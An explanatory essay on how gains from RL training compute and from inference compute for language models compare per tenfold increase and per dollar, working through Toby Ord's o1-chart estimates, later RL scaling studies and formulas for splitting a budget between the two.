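# Gains per tenfold increase and gains per dollar in comparing RL and inference compute

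## What are RL compute and inference compute, and why are their returns drawn on a log scale?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can improve a model's answers by using more computing power, or compute. They can use it to train the model before anyone uses it, or to let the finished model work longer on each question. The budgets for training and for answering questions can differ enormously, so multiples are a poor guide to cost. Increasing a $1 million budget tenfold costs an extra $9 million, while tripling a $500 million budget costs an extra $1 billion.

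The multiples ten and three come from an ongoing dispute. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that ten times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it think three times as long. With the two budgets above, the tenfold increase costs less than a hundredth as much as the threefold one, even though needing the larger multiple makes RL look worse.

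The budgets are illustrative, but sums of both sizes do occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the compute for one leading training run at about $500 million. At the small end, the research institute Epoch AI cites a January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that RL was then so new that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million could bring "huge gains". Epoch AI was unsure whether he had an actual model in mind.

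### Training, which a developer pays for once per model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of general information but has not specifically practised working through hard problems.

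RL comes afterwards. The form discussed here uses tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and computer code. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The training program picks a batch of problems, and the model writes several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. A checker scores the rollouts, for instance by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running the code against tests. The training program then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely, and the adjusted model writes rollouts for the next batch.

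In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times so that the program can compare each rollout's score with the others. The program subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem even though the developer has paid for eight rollouts.

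In pretraining the text already exists, and nearly all the compute goes into learning from it. In RL the model has to produce its own training material, and it has to keep producing more because every adjustment to the model makes the old rollouts out of date. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90% of the time in a training step. Their own measurements were lower, at 49% for ordinary workloads and 58% for workloads with longer reasoning. All these figures are for systems that wait for every rollout to finish before adjusting the model, and they measure time, which is only a rough stand-in for money.

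A large part of RL compute goes to having the model answer questions, and developers generate these rollouts with the same software that serves answers to customers. But during RL the developer asks the questions, before release, so the cost is the same whether the model later has a thousand users or a hundred million.

A developer pays for training once per model and pays again for the next one. Epoch AI also points out that the main training run may be only part of the expense, since a company may have to run many parallel experiments to find out which problems and methods work. None of this spending grows with the number of questions users ask the model.

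### Inference, which someone pays for at every answer

Inference is the use of a trained model by a person or a program. The compute it takes per answer grows with the number of tokens the model generates. RL has raised that number, because a model trained with RL, usually called a reasoning model, writes out a chain of thought before it answers. It breaks the problem into parts, tries an approach, and sometimes starts again after finding a mistake. The tokens in the chain of thought are called reasoning tokens.

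According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, customers pay for reasoning tokens as output, although they can't see them. A single answer may need anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Customers can ask for more or less thinking through an effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "max". If a customer sets a tight limit on length, the model can use it up on reasoning, and the customer then pays without getting a visible answer.

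When Epoch AI ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its benchmarks, the model produced 10 to 20 times as many output tokens with extended thinking on as with it off, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

The total cost depends on how many people use the model. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts a typical query at around one cent. If tripling the length of an answer triples its cost, the increase for one answer is only two cents. Over 50 billion answers, however, the original bill is $500 million, and tripling the length adds $1 billion. That is the second budget from the opening example. It is part of cumulative inference spending, which is the cost of all the answers a model gives over its period of use.

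A company that charges by the token can pass much of this cost on to its customers, but one that sells flat monthly subscriptions has to absorb more of it, at least until it raises the price or limits use. In both cases, an improvement from longer thinking costs money again with each question, whereas an improvement from training carries into every later answer at no further training cost. Ord adds that a developer cannot make up the cost of longer thinking in volume, because it rises with volume.

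### What a logarithmic axis does to a cost

Charts of reasoning models usually plot test score on the vertical axis against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Each centimetre along a logarithmic axis multiplies compute by the same factor, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100.

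Take an invented model whose score rises by 20 percentage points each time its compute goes up tenfold. On a logarithmic axis its scores form a straight line, a pattern that researchers call log-linear. The costs look like this:

| Score | Total compute, in units | Extra compute for this step | Extra cost at $1,000 a unit | Extra cost at $1 million a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | – | – | – |
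| 40% | 10 | 9 | $9,000 | $9 million |
| 60% | 100 | 90 | $90,000 | $90 million |
| 80% | 1,000 | 900 | $900,000 | $900 million |

Each of the three steps takes ten times as much compute as the one before and brings the same gain. All three are equally wide on the chart.

The log scale is practical because an ordinary axis running from 0 to 1,000 units would squeeze the first three points into the left-hand tenth of the chart. But a reader who forgets about the axis will think that each equal gain takes the same amount of extra compute. Ord complained about this in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research non-profit Forethought. He compares these charts with the one of Moore's law, which shows the number of transistors on a chip over time. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line makes explosive growth look modest, whereas a logarithmic horizontal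 axis makes fast-growing costs look modest.

That complaint is right about the shape of the curve, but how much it matters depends on what a unit costs. The last two columns of the table show the same line at two different prices. If a unit costs $1,000, the whole climb from 20% to 80% costs just under $1 million, which a large AI company would hardly hesitate to spend. If a unit costs $1 million, the same climb costs nearly $1 billion. The two cases have the same slope but a different base, which is the amount already spent before the increase. Readers can't find the base on the chart unless the axis is numbered.

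If a developer finds a way to reach every score with a tenth of the compute, the whole line moves one order of magnitude to the left and its slope stays the same. Each step still takes a tenfold increase in compute, but that increase now costs a tenth as much.

Real curves do not stay straight. A score cannot pass 100%, and some methods stop improving well below that, so the line flattens towards a ceiling that it will not pass however much compute the developer adds. The line is often flat at the bottom as well, which makes the full curve an S. The stretch from about 20% to about 80% tends to look straight, and most published charts show that stretch. A straight stretch does not prove that a method is clever. The Forethought essay cites experiments that also produced close to a straight line, in which researchers simply ran a model on the same problem up to thousands of times and counted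 the problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

### The chart that started the dispute

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in a post titled *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The post includes two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a three-hour, 15-question contest for strong mathematics students in American high schools. Accuracy is the share of problems the model gets right with a single attempt. The left chart plots it against the compute spent on RL training, and the right chart plots it against the compute spent on answering. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers on them. Accuracy climbs steadily in both charts, which the caption presents as evidence that o1 improves with both kinds of compute.

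Although the axes have no numbers, Ord worked out that each panel covers about two orders of magnitude and that the line on the left is about half as steep as the line on the right. Readers can recover multiples and slopes of this kind without the numbers, but not the dollar amounts.

The two panels also measure different things. The left-hand axis shows the compute OpenAI used for RL, excluding pretraining, and the right-hand axis shows the compute o1 used to answer test questions. One reader, in a comment under *o1 a technical primer*, guessed that a single call to a model has to use perhaps eight orders of magnitude less compute than training for the business to stay viable. The guess is plausible, since a one-cent answer and a $1 million training run are exactly eight orders of magnitude apart. To compare total compute across the panels, one would have to multiply the right-hand axis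 by the number of answers o1 went on to give, which could not be known on the day of release.

We can therefore compare the two lines by gain per tenfold increase or by gain per dollar. The gain per tenfold increase is how many points the score rises when a developer multiplies one kind of compute by ten, which is the slope on a logarithmic chart. The gain per dollar is how many points one more dollar adds, which depends on both the slope and how much the developer already spends. In the table, the gain per tenfold increase is 20 points at every step, while the gain per dollar at the last step is a hundredth of what it was at the first.

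A kind of compute can yield small gains per tenfold increase but large gains per dollar if spending on it starts low enough. Ord thinks this happened with RL. He calls its scaling "breathtakingly inefficient" but judges that RL training had "so far been a good deal", because developers began by spending so little on it.

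## Where does the claim that RL needs 10,000 times the compute come from?

The number comes from Ord's reading of the two o1 charts. He concluded that matching the improvement o1 gets from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The 10,000 is a multiple of earlier RL compute, so we can't work out a dollar cost from it.

### Reading the two slopes

On the right-hand chart, o1's accuracy on the AIME rises from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grows 100-fold. Ord considers this fairly typical. He finds almost the same increase for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. But some models level off below 80% or improve at a different rate, often a slower one.

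On the left-hand chart, 100 times as much RL compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or about 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Inference gains about 30 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

RL's slope is half that of inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute, which means squaring the factor that inference needs. A factor of 100 becomes 10,000, and a factor of about 3.2 becomes 10, which gives the "ten times the RL for three times the thinking" rule. The difference is much smaller for small improvements. An improvement that takes 10% more thinking takes 21% more RL compute.

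### The checks on later models

The o1 chart covers RL only between 33% and 66% accuracy, so Ord extrapolates the rest. He checks the extrapolation against a chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3, the successor to o1. This chart plots accuracy on another version of the AIME during RL training, with o1 covering three orders of magnitude of compute and o3 one more. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over these four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. This is the best of his checks because it covers most of the range he had to extrapolate, although it joins the training of two different models into one line.

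His other check uses token counts. If ten times the RL compute raises scores as much as about three times the thinking, a model with ten times the RL compute should reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. According to Ord, o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and OpenAI's chart comparing the two shows o1 needing about three times as many tokens to match o3. That fits the prediction, although any other improvement OpenAI made between the two models would also have lowered o3's token count.

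Ord makes the same comparison between o3 and GPT-5. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. But he has no figure for the RL compute in this case. He infers from the token counts that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase, so this comparison can't also be evidence for the slope.

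He has no training curves for other companies. He argues that their models are roughly on a par with OpenAI's, which suggests that none of them gets notably more out of scaling RL. That argument is weak because two companies can reach the same score with very different amounts of RL compute, and their budgets are secret.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts' slopes rest on few points, that the compute axes have no numbers, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. The missing numbers are now less of a problem, because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of Ord's essay, reproduces a copy of the o1 chart on which OpenAI labeled the relative compute, and both axes do span a factor of 100. The small number of points still matters, because modest errors in reading a slope become large errors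 in the factor. If the slope from Ord's own reading of 33% to 66% isn't rounded down to half, the factor is about 4,300 instead of 10,000. The o3 curve gives about 7,400.

### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

Ord also estimated how much RL compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the model before. Ord cites two earlier estimates, by Andy Jones (2021) from work on board games and by Epoch AI (2023), that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. He then squares the 1,000, following his own rule for converting inference compute to RL compute, and gets 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

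In orders of magnitude, the calculation is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. The first 2 is the jump in pretraining. The 1.5 converts pretraining into inference, and the last 2 converts inference into RL. Because the product is an exponent, a small error in either conversion changes the answer a great deal:

| Orders of magnitude of inference per order of pretraining | RL needs 1.5 times as many orders as inference | RL needs 2 times as many | RL needs 2.5 times as many |
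|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5,600x | 100,000x | 1.8 million x |
| 1.5 | 32,000x | 1 million x | 32 million x |
| 1.75 | 180,000x | 10 million x | 560 million x |

Ord's figure is in the middle of the table. The largest result is 100,000 times the smallest, even though neither conversion changes by more than a quarter anywhere in the table. Ord's unrounded reading of the o1 chart, a ratio of about 1.8, would give roughly 285,000.

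Ord also draws the two conversions from different kinds of systems, one partly from programs that play board games and the other from language models taking a mathematics contest. No single test could show the whole jump. At 15 points per tenfold increase, six orders of magnitude would add 90 points, so the line would have to stay straight from about 5% to 95%. The estimate therefore makes sense only if the same ratios hold as models improve and move to harder tests. Ord calls it an educated guess, which is consistent with the table.

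### Why would RL climb more slowly?

Ord connects the low slope to how little a model learns from each unit of RL compute. In pretraining, the model predicts a token and immediately gets the right one to compare with, so every token teaches it something. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens and get back a single verdict, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does. His earlier essay on the subject, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of training. (This ten-thousandth and the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute are separate estimates that happen to look alike.)

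In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob pointed out a problem with this explanation. A constant penalty moves the line on a logarithmic chart to the right without changing its slope, just as a constant saving moves it to the left. If the model learns a ten-thousandth as much from each unit of compute, the line moves by four orders of magnitude, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds as many points as before. The slope falls only if the penalty grows as training continues.

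The commenter suggested three ways this could happen. First, as a model gets better, its verdicts become more predictable and carry less information. A verdict on a problem the model solves half the time carries one bit, while one on a problem it solves 95% of the time carries about 0.3 bits. Harder problems would help with that, and a similar decline may happen in pretraining anyway. Second, rollouts could get longer, so that each verdict takes more compute. Third, the model could overfit, becoming so specialised in its practice problems that less of what it learns helps on the test.

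Better training problems would reduce overfitting. The commenter argued that developers had so far found it cheaper to add compute than data because RL compute started so low, and that this would change as compute became expensive. He therefore expected the RL slope to move partway towards the pretraining slope. He guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, whereas Ord's chain implies 3 times as many. For a GPT-sized jump, this means 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000.

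Ord agreed that his explanation had the wrong shape and tried to fix it with the second suggestion. He pointed to a chart in the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1. R1's rollouts grew from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step.

Suppose a rollout's length is proportional to the number of steps so far. Step *n* then uses *n* units of compute, and the first *n* steps together use 1 + 2 + … + *n* units, which is about *n*²/2. Ten times as many steps therefore use 100 times as much compute. If the score rises by 30 points for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by 30 points for each 100-fold increase in compute. That is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, half the slope measured against steps.

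The derivation works, but with R1's numbers, the slope is divided by about 1.7 rather than 2. R1's rollouts were already 500 tokens long at the start, so going from 800 to 8,000 steps takes about 51 times as much compute instead of 100.

The repair also assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this by citing a report by Meta of such a pattern in the training scores of its model Muse Spark.

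Ord's chain requires an RL slope one third as steep as the pretraining slope. Even if lengthening rollouts fully halve the RL slope, they leave a factor of 1.5 unexplained. They could explain the whole gap only if inference and pretraining had the same slope, which would contradict the 1.5 in his chain. Ord himself said that the repair depends on a couple of fairly big assumptions.

If the repair is right, though, developers have some control over the low slope. The commenter noted that developers could keep rollouts from growing, although they have less reason to do so while good problems are scarcer than compute.

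### Does the slope depend on how a developer does RL?

Epoch AI makes a broader version of this point. It agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can solve by thinking longer, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL compute. It suggests he may even understate the returns to inference, because he mostly leaves out methods such as generating many answers and picking the best. But it doubts that the RL slope on the o1 chart is a fixed property of RL. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the training cost, so the company was under little pressure to use RL compute efficiently.

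Its evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes. A recipe is the full set of choices a developer makes about how to generate rollouts, score them and adjust the model, and a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 problems held back from this set 16 times.

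They first tested individual choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then removed one ingredient at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, to see whether each still helped. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after the developer has spent compute C on RL, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, so a larger C_mid moves the curve to the right. B sets how steep the curve is. On a logarithmic chart, the slope at the halfway point is proportional to B times the total gain, A − R₀.

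For the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results for the next 50,000. According to that curve, the model had made about 46% of its total possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. That tenfold increase produced about half of the total possible gain, and another could add almost nothing. Because the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute varies this much along the curve, anyone quoting it needs to specify which part of the curve it comes from.

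The fitted values for some of the other runs show what moves the curve and what tilts it:

| Run | Halfway point, in GPU-hours | Steepness B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |
| Trained on maths and code, tested on maths | 2,896 | 2.05 | 59.5% |
| Trained on maths and code, tested on code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% |

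Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the halfway point but hardly changed B. That looks much more like the commenter's sideways shift than a tilt. However, it doesn't directly test Ord's repair, which depends on answers growing during training, because the limit stayed fixed during each run.

The last two rows come from a single run. A tenfold increase in compute centred on the halfway point yields roughly 83% of the total gain in maths but only 56% in code. A slope measured on a mathematics contest may therefore be a poor predictor of gains on other tasks. Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for anything but the AIME.

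Small differences in B mean little. The researchers got values between 1.56 and 1.70 for the largest run alone, depending on which part of it they fitted. They give an error margin of 0.02 for the ceilings but say a margin for B is hard to estimate.

The spread between whole recipes is larger. Epoch AI reads one of the study's charts as showing more than twice the slope for ScaleRL as for GRPO, the common method of comparing each rollout with its group's average. Some of that gap may come from instability in the GRPO run, which Khatri and colleagues report began after 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers reached the length limit. Changing a single ingredient has less effect. When the researchers replaced ScaleRL's formula for adjusting the model with an older one and refitted the curves with a common ceiling, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77.

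If a better recipe could double the slope on the o1 chart, performance would rise as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and his 1,000,000 to 1,000. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how good the o1 recipe already was. ScaleRL's runs were also far smaller than the training of o1 and o3, and Epoch AI warns that the two aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied training tasks have probably improved the slope since o3, but it doesn't offer a training curve from a newer frontier model as evidence.

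### Slopes measured in 2026

Pretraining can change the slope too, not just the recipe. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute in models with different amounts of pretraining. They used chess to keep the experiments affordable. They pretrained small models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, where a model earned a point only if every move in its solution was correct.

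Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain, the RL slope, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Larger models also gained more, but the effect was weaker. The researchers then started RL from 14 points in the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter language model, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and the RL slope for mathematics problems rose in the same way.

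So the slope on the o1 chart may partly reflect the base model OpenAI started from, and RL on a better-pretrained model could climb faster. This also complicates Ord's chain, which treats the exchange rate between pretraining and RL as fixed. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to large models. The chess runs used at most about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for RL, while Ord's figure for pretraining a frontier model is roughly 10²⁵. Shen and colleagues present the pattern as a local trend, and they found that it broke down on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to their ceiling.

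Cheng and colleagues tested how far ahead such a line can predict. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an S-curve to each run, and over those 200 steps the two fits were often almost impossible to tell apart. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

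Predictions for mathematics and the average score held up well over this doubling, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Ord's line through the o1 and o3 results is based on data spanning four orders of magnitude, much more than a doubling. His estimate for a GPT-sized jump extends the same slope over six orders of magnitude.

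## How does a gain per tenfold increase become a gain per dollar?

All the slopes measured so far are gains per tenfold increase, but a developer deciding what to pay for next needs the gain per dollar. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, distinguishes scaling results, which describe how quality responds to one resource when everything else is held fixed, from allocation claims, which are claims that one way of dividing a budget is better than another. Readers often confuse the two. "RL climbs half as steeply as inference" is a scaling result, and nobody can turn it into an allocation claim without specifying the budgets.

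Ord's essay has no formula for doing this, but his two slopes and a little calculus are enough to derive one.

### What does one more dollar buy?

Suppose the score rises log-linearly with both kinds of spending:

score = a · log₁₀(R) + b · log₁₀(I) + constant

Here R is the number of dollars spent on RL and I is cumulative inference spending. The gains per tenfold increase are a for RL and b for inference. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a is about 15 points and b about 30. Pretraining sits in the constant, because the developer has already paid for it whichever option it chooses. (Emadi accepts this treatment for a decision about one deployment but would add pretraining back in when comparing whole technologies.)

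Adding one dollar to R multiplies it by 1 + 1/R, and the logarithm of that is very nearly 1/(R · ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3. The same goes for I. So the gains per dollar are:

- for RL, a / (R · ln 10)
- for inference, b / (I · ln 10)

The gain from the next dollar is inversely proportional to current spending, so a developer that already spends twice as much gains half as much from it. Let a and b be the gains per tenfold increase in RL and inference compute, and let R and I be the current spending on each. The next dollar gains more from RL than from inference as long as a/R is larger than b/I, or equivalently, as long as R is below (a/b) · I. If a is half of b, R must be below I/2.

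If a company spends $500 million on inference and $10 million on RL, another $1 million of RL adds about 0.62 points, while another $1 million of inference adds about 0.026. RL adds 24 times as much, even though its line on the chart is half as steep. This advantage disappears when RL spending reaches $250 million.

Extra inference compute raises the score only if each answer gets more of it, so using the total, I, in the formula assumes a fixed number of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore writes total compute as training compute plus N times the compute per answer, where N is the number of answers. If N is fixed, using I makes no difference, because log₁₀(N) only adds to the constant. But if twice as many people use the model, I doubles while the score stays the same, and the limit for RL doubles too. According to the guide, at the best split an extra unit of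 compute per answer has to raise the score N times as much as an extra unit of training compute, because the developer pays for it N times.

### What does a whole tenfold step cost?

Developers tend to scale RL by large factors, so the gain from the next dollar can mislead them. Multiplying RL spending by k adds a · log₁₀(k) points. With a equal to half of b, inference adds the same number of points when it grows by the square root of k. The two bills are:

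- for RL, (k − 1) · R
- for inference, (√k − 1) · I

Since k − 1 equals (√k − 1)(√k + 1), RL is cheaper as long as R is below I / (√k + 1).

| RL multiplied by | Inference multiplied by, for the same gain | RL is cheaper while R is below | Limit if I is $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| barely more than 1 | barely more than 1 | I/2 | $250 million |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.24 · I | $120 million |
| 100 | 10 | I/11 | $45 million |
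| 10,000 | 100 | I/101 | $5 million |

The limit falls as the step grows because most of the cost of a large step comes at its end, when RL spending is already high. In the bottom row, RL spending at the limit would rise from $5 million to about $50 billion, and a hundredfold increase in inference would cost about the same. With an inference bill of this size, almost no company could afford either increase in Ord's best-known pair. A company might realistically choose between a tenfold increase in RL and a threefold increase in inference.

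### An example in which the cheaper option changes

Let a developer have a model with $100 million of pretraining behind it and $500 million of expected inference spending. Making every answer 3.16 times as expensive adds $1,081 million to the bill. Ten times the RL gives the same 15 points, at a cost that depends on where RL starts:

| RL spending | Extra cost of RL | Extra cost of inference for the same gain | Points per extra $100 million of RL |
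|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | $1,081 million | 16.7 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | $1,081 million | 1.7 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | $1,081 million | 0.17 |

Inference yields about 1.4 points per extra $100 million. RL is twelve times cheaper than inference in the top row and eight times more expensive in the bottom row, even though the slopes are the same in all three rows.

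Total training cost, including pretraining, grows by a factor of 1.8 in the top row, 5.5 in the middle row and 9.2 in the bottom row. Pretraining makes the first tenfold increase in RL look small beside the total, but hardly matters by the last. Pretraining doesn't affect which option is cheaper.

The two costs in the middle row are close. If the RL step ran 25% over budget, longer answers would be slightly cheaper. The result also depends on the ratio of the slopes, because the matching inference factor is k raised to the power a/b. If RL were only a third as steep as inference, that factor would be 2.15 instead of 3.16, and the inference bill would be $577 million, less than the cost of the RL step. If a better recipe made RL as steep as inference, as Epoch AI thinks possible, the matching step would be a tenfold increase in inference for $4.5 billion, and RL would be much cheaper. Neither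 change would reverse the result in the top or bottom row.

A developer can also increase RL by less than a factor of ten. At $200 million of RL, a tenfold increase costs $1.8 billion and adds less per dollar than longer answers do, but the next dollar of RL still adds more than the next dollar of inference. The cheapest plan is to increase RL alone until it reaches $250 million, then increase both together. Raising RL from $10 million to $250 million costs $240 million and adds 21 points. Gaining 21 points through inference alone would require answers five times as expensive, for an extra $2 billion.

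### How should a developer divide a whole budget?

At the best split, the next dollar must bring the same gain whether it goes to RL or to inference, since otherwise the developer could move a dollar from one to the other and get a higher score. The gain per dollar is the gain per tenfold increase divided by the amount already spent on that use (and by ln 10). So the gains per dollar are equal only if spending is in the same ratio as the gains per tenfold increase. If a tenfold increase adds 15 points for RL and 30 for inference, RL gets one third of the money and inference two thirds, whatever the total.

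Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* contains a general proof of this for training as a whole. Suppose a developer can keep a model's performance unchanged by trading β orders of magnitude of training compute for α orders of magnitude of inference compute. The cheapest way to reach that performance is then to spend α/(α + β) of the budget on training and β/(α + β) on inference. If two orders of magnitude of RL compute trade for one of inference compute, β is 2 and α is 1, so the shares are again one third for RL and two thirds for inference.

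In Epoch AI's one-for-one example, a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it increases training compute tenfold, it can cut inference compute tenfold without changing quality, so it uses 20 units in total instead of 101. It can keep shifting compute between the two until a shift in either direction saves nothing. This trade-off has to hold only near the lab's current spending, not over many orders of magnitude.

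In the $500 million example, the developer spends $10 million on RL and $500 million on inference. Splitting the same $510 million one to two would put $170 million into RL and $340 million into inference. By the formula, the model would lose 5 points from shorter answers and gain more than 18 from RL, for a net gain of about 13 points at no extra cost.

Large gaps between multiples become small gaps between shares. A factor of 10,000 for RL against a factor of 100 for inference leads to a split of one to two, so RL still gets a third of the compute. Epoch AI similarly observes that one kind of compute would get more than ten times the other's share only if one order of magnitude of it matched more than ten orders of magnitude of the other.

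Pretraining can be added as a third log-linear term. Ord's chain of conversions puts the gains per tenfold increase in pretraining, inference and RL compute in the ratio 3:2:1. The best shares of the budget would then be a half, a third and a sixth, so RL would get a quarter of the money spent on training (pretraining plus RL). A commenter whom Ord calls Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining for the same gain, which would give RL 33% to 40%. Their estimates of the RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the ways of dividing a training budget today that follow from them differ much less.

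### Do the shares stay the same as budgets grow?

They stay constant only if the ratio of the two gains per tenfold increase stays constant. Log-linear returns guarantee that, but other curves don't, and the curves can be hard to tell apart over a short range.

Suppose each input removes its own part of the model's error, and each part shrinks as a power of spending:

error = A / Rᵖ + D / I^q

The best split keeps R^(p+1) proportional to I^(q+1). If p is smaller than q, RL reduces error more slowly than inference does, and RL's share grows as the budget grows. This happens because inference soon removes most of the error it can, and most of what remains is error that only RL reduces. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives a similar balance condition for a simple mathematical model in which a fixed budget is split between training examples and repeated attempts at each test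 question.

Now suppose that the inputs add powers of spending to the score:

score = A · Rᵖ + D · I^q

When both exponents are between zero and one, the best split keeps R^(1−p) proportional to I^(1−q). If p is again the smaller exponent, RL's share shrinks as the budget grows, because the gain per tenfold increase rises faster for inference than for RL.

To see how large the drift can be, let the exponents be 0.25 for RL and 0.5 for inference, and start each case at one third RL. These are illustrative calculations with invented exponents:

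| Form of the returns | RL share at the start | After a tenfold increase in total budget | After a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Each input removes its own part of the error | 33% | 43% | 54% |
| Each input adds a power of spending | 33% | 18% | 9% |

RL scales worse than inference in both of the lower rows, but its share of spending rises in one and falls in the other, so knowing which input scales worse isn't enough to predict where the money should go. The bottom row's scores add powers of spending, which would make them curve upwards on a logarithmic chart. The o1 and o3 charts don't curve upwards, so the bottom row fits the published curves least well if we take their scores at face value.

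### The forum exchange about shares

In the comments under Ord's essay, one commenter argued that there is a best ratio of pretraining to RL for any given total of compute, and that if the two scale differently, this ratio will rise or fall without bound until nearly all the compute goes to one of them. Ord agreed that the best split gives something to each. He said a simple calculation suggests scaling up RL by one order of magnitude for every two of inference, for instance 100 times the RL with 10,000 times the inference. RL could then become an ever smaller fraction of the compute.

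Ord doesn't show the calculation, and the result doesn't follow from log-linear returns. If returns are log-linear, spending on RL and inference should be in a ratio of one to two, and both budgets should grow by the same number of orders of magnitude.

Ord's step would take a developer at the best split from $250 million in RL and $500 million in inference to $25 billion in RL and $5 trillion in inference. The formula gives a gain of 150 points, 30 from RL and 120 from inference. This agrees with Ord's remark that RL would contribute 20% of the improvement. No single test has 150 points to gain, so the total would have to span a series of harder tests. Multiplying both budgets by about 2,150 would produce the same gain for $1.6 trillion, about a third of the cost of Ord's step. Under log-linear returns, Ord's step could end at the best split only if the developer had started by spending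 50 times as much on RL as on inference.

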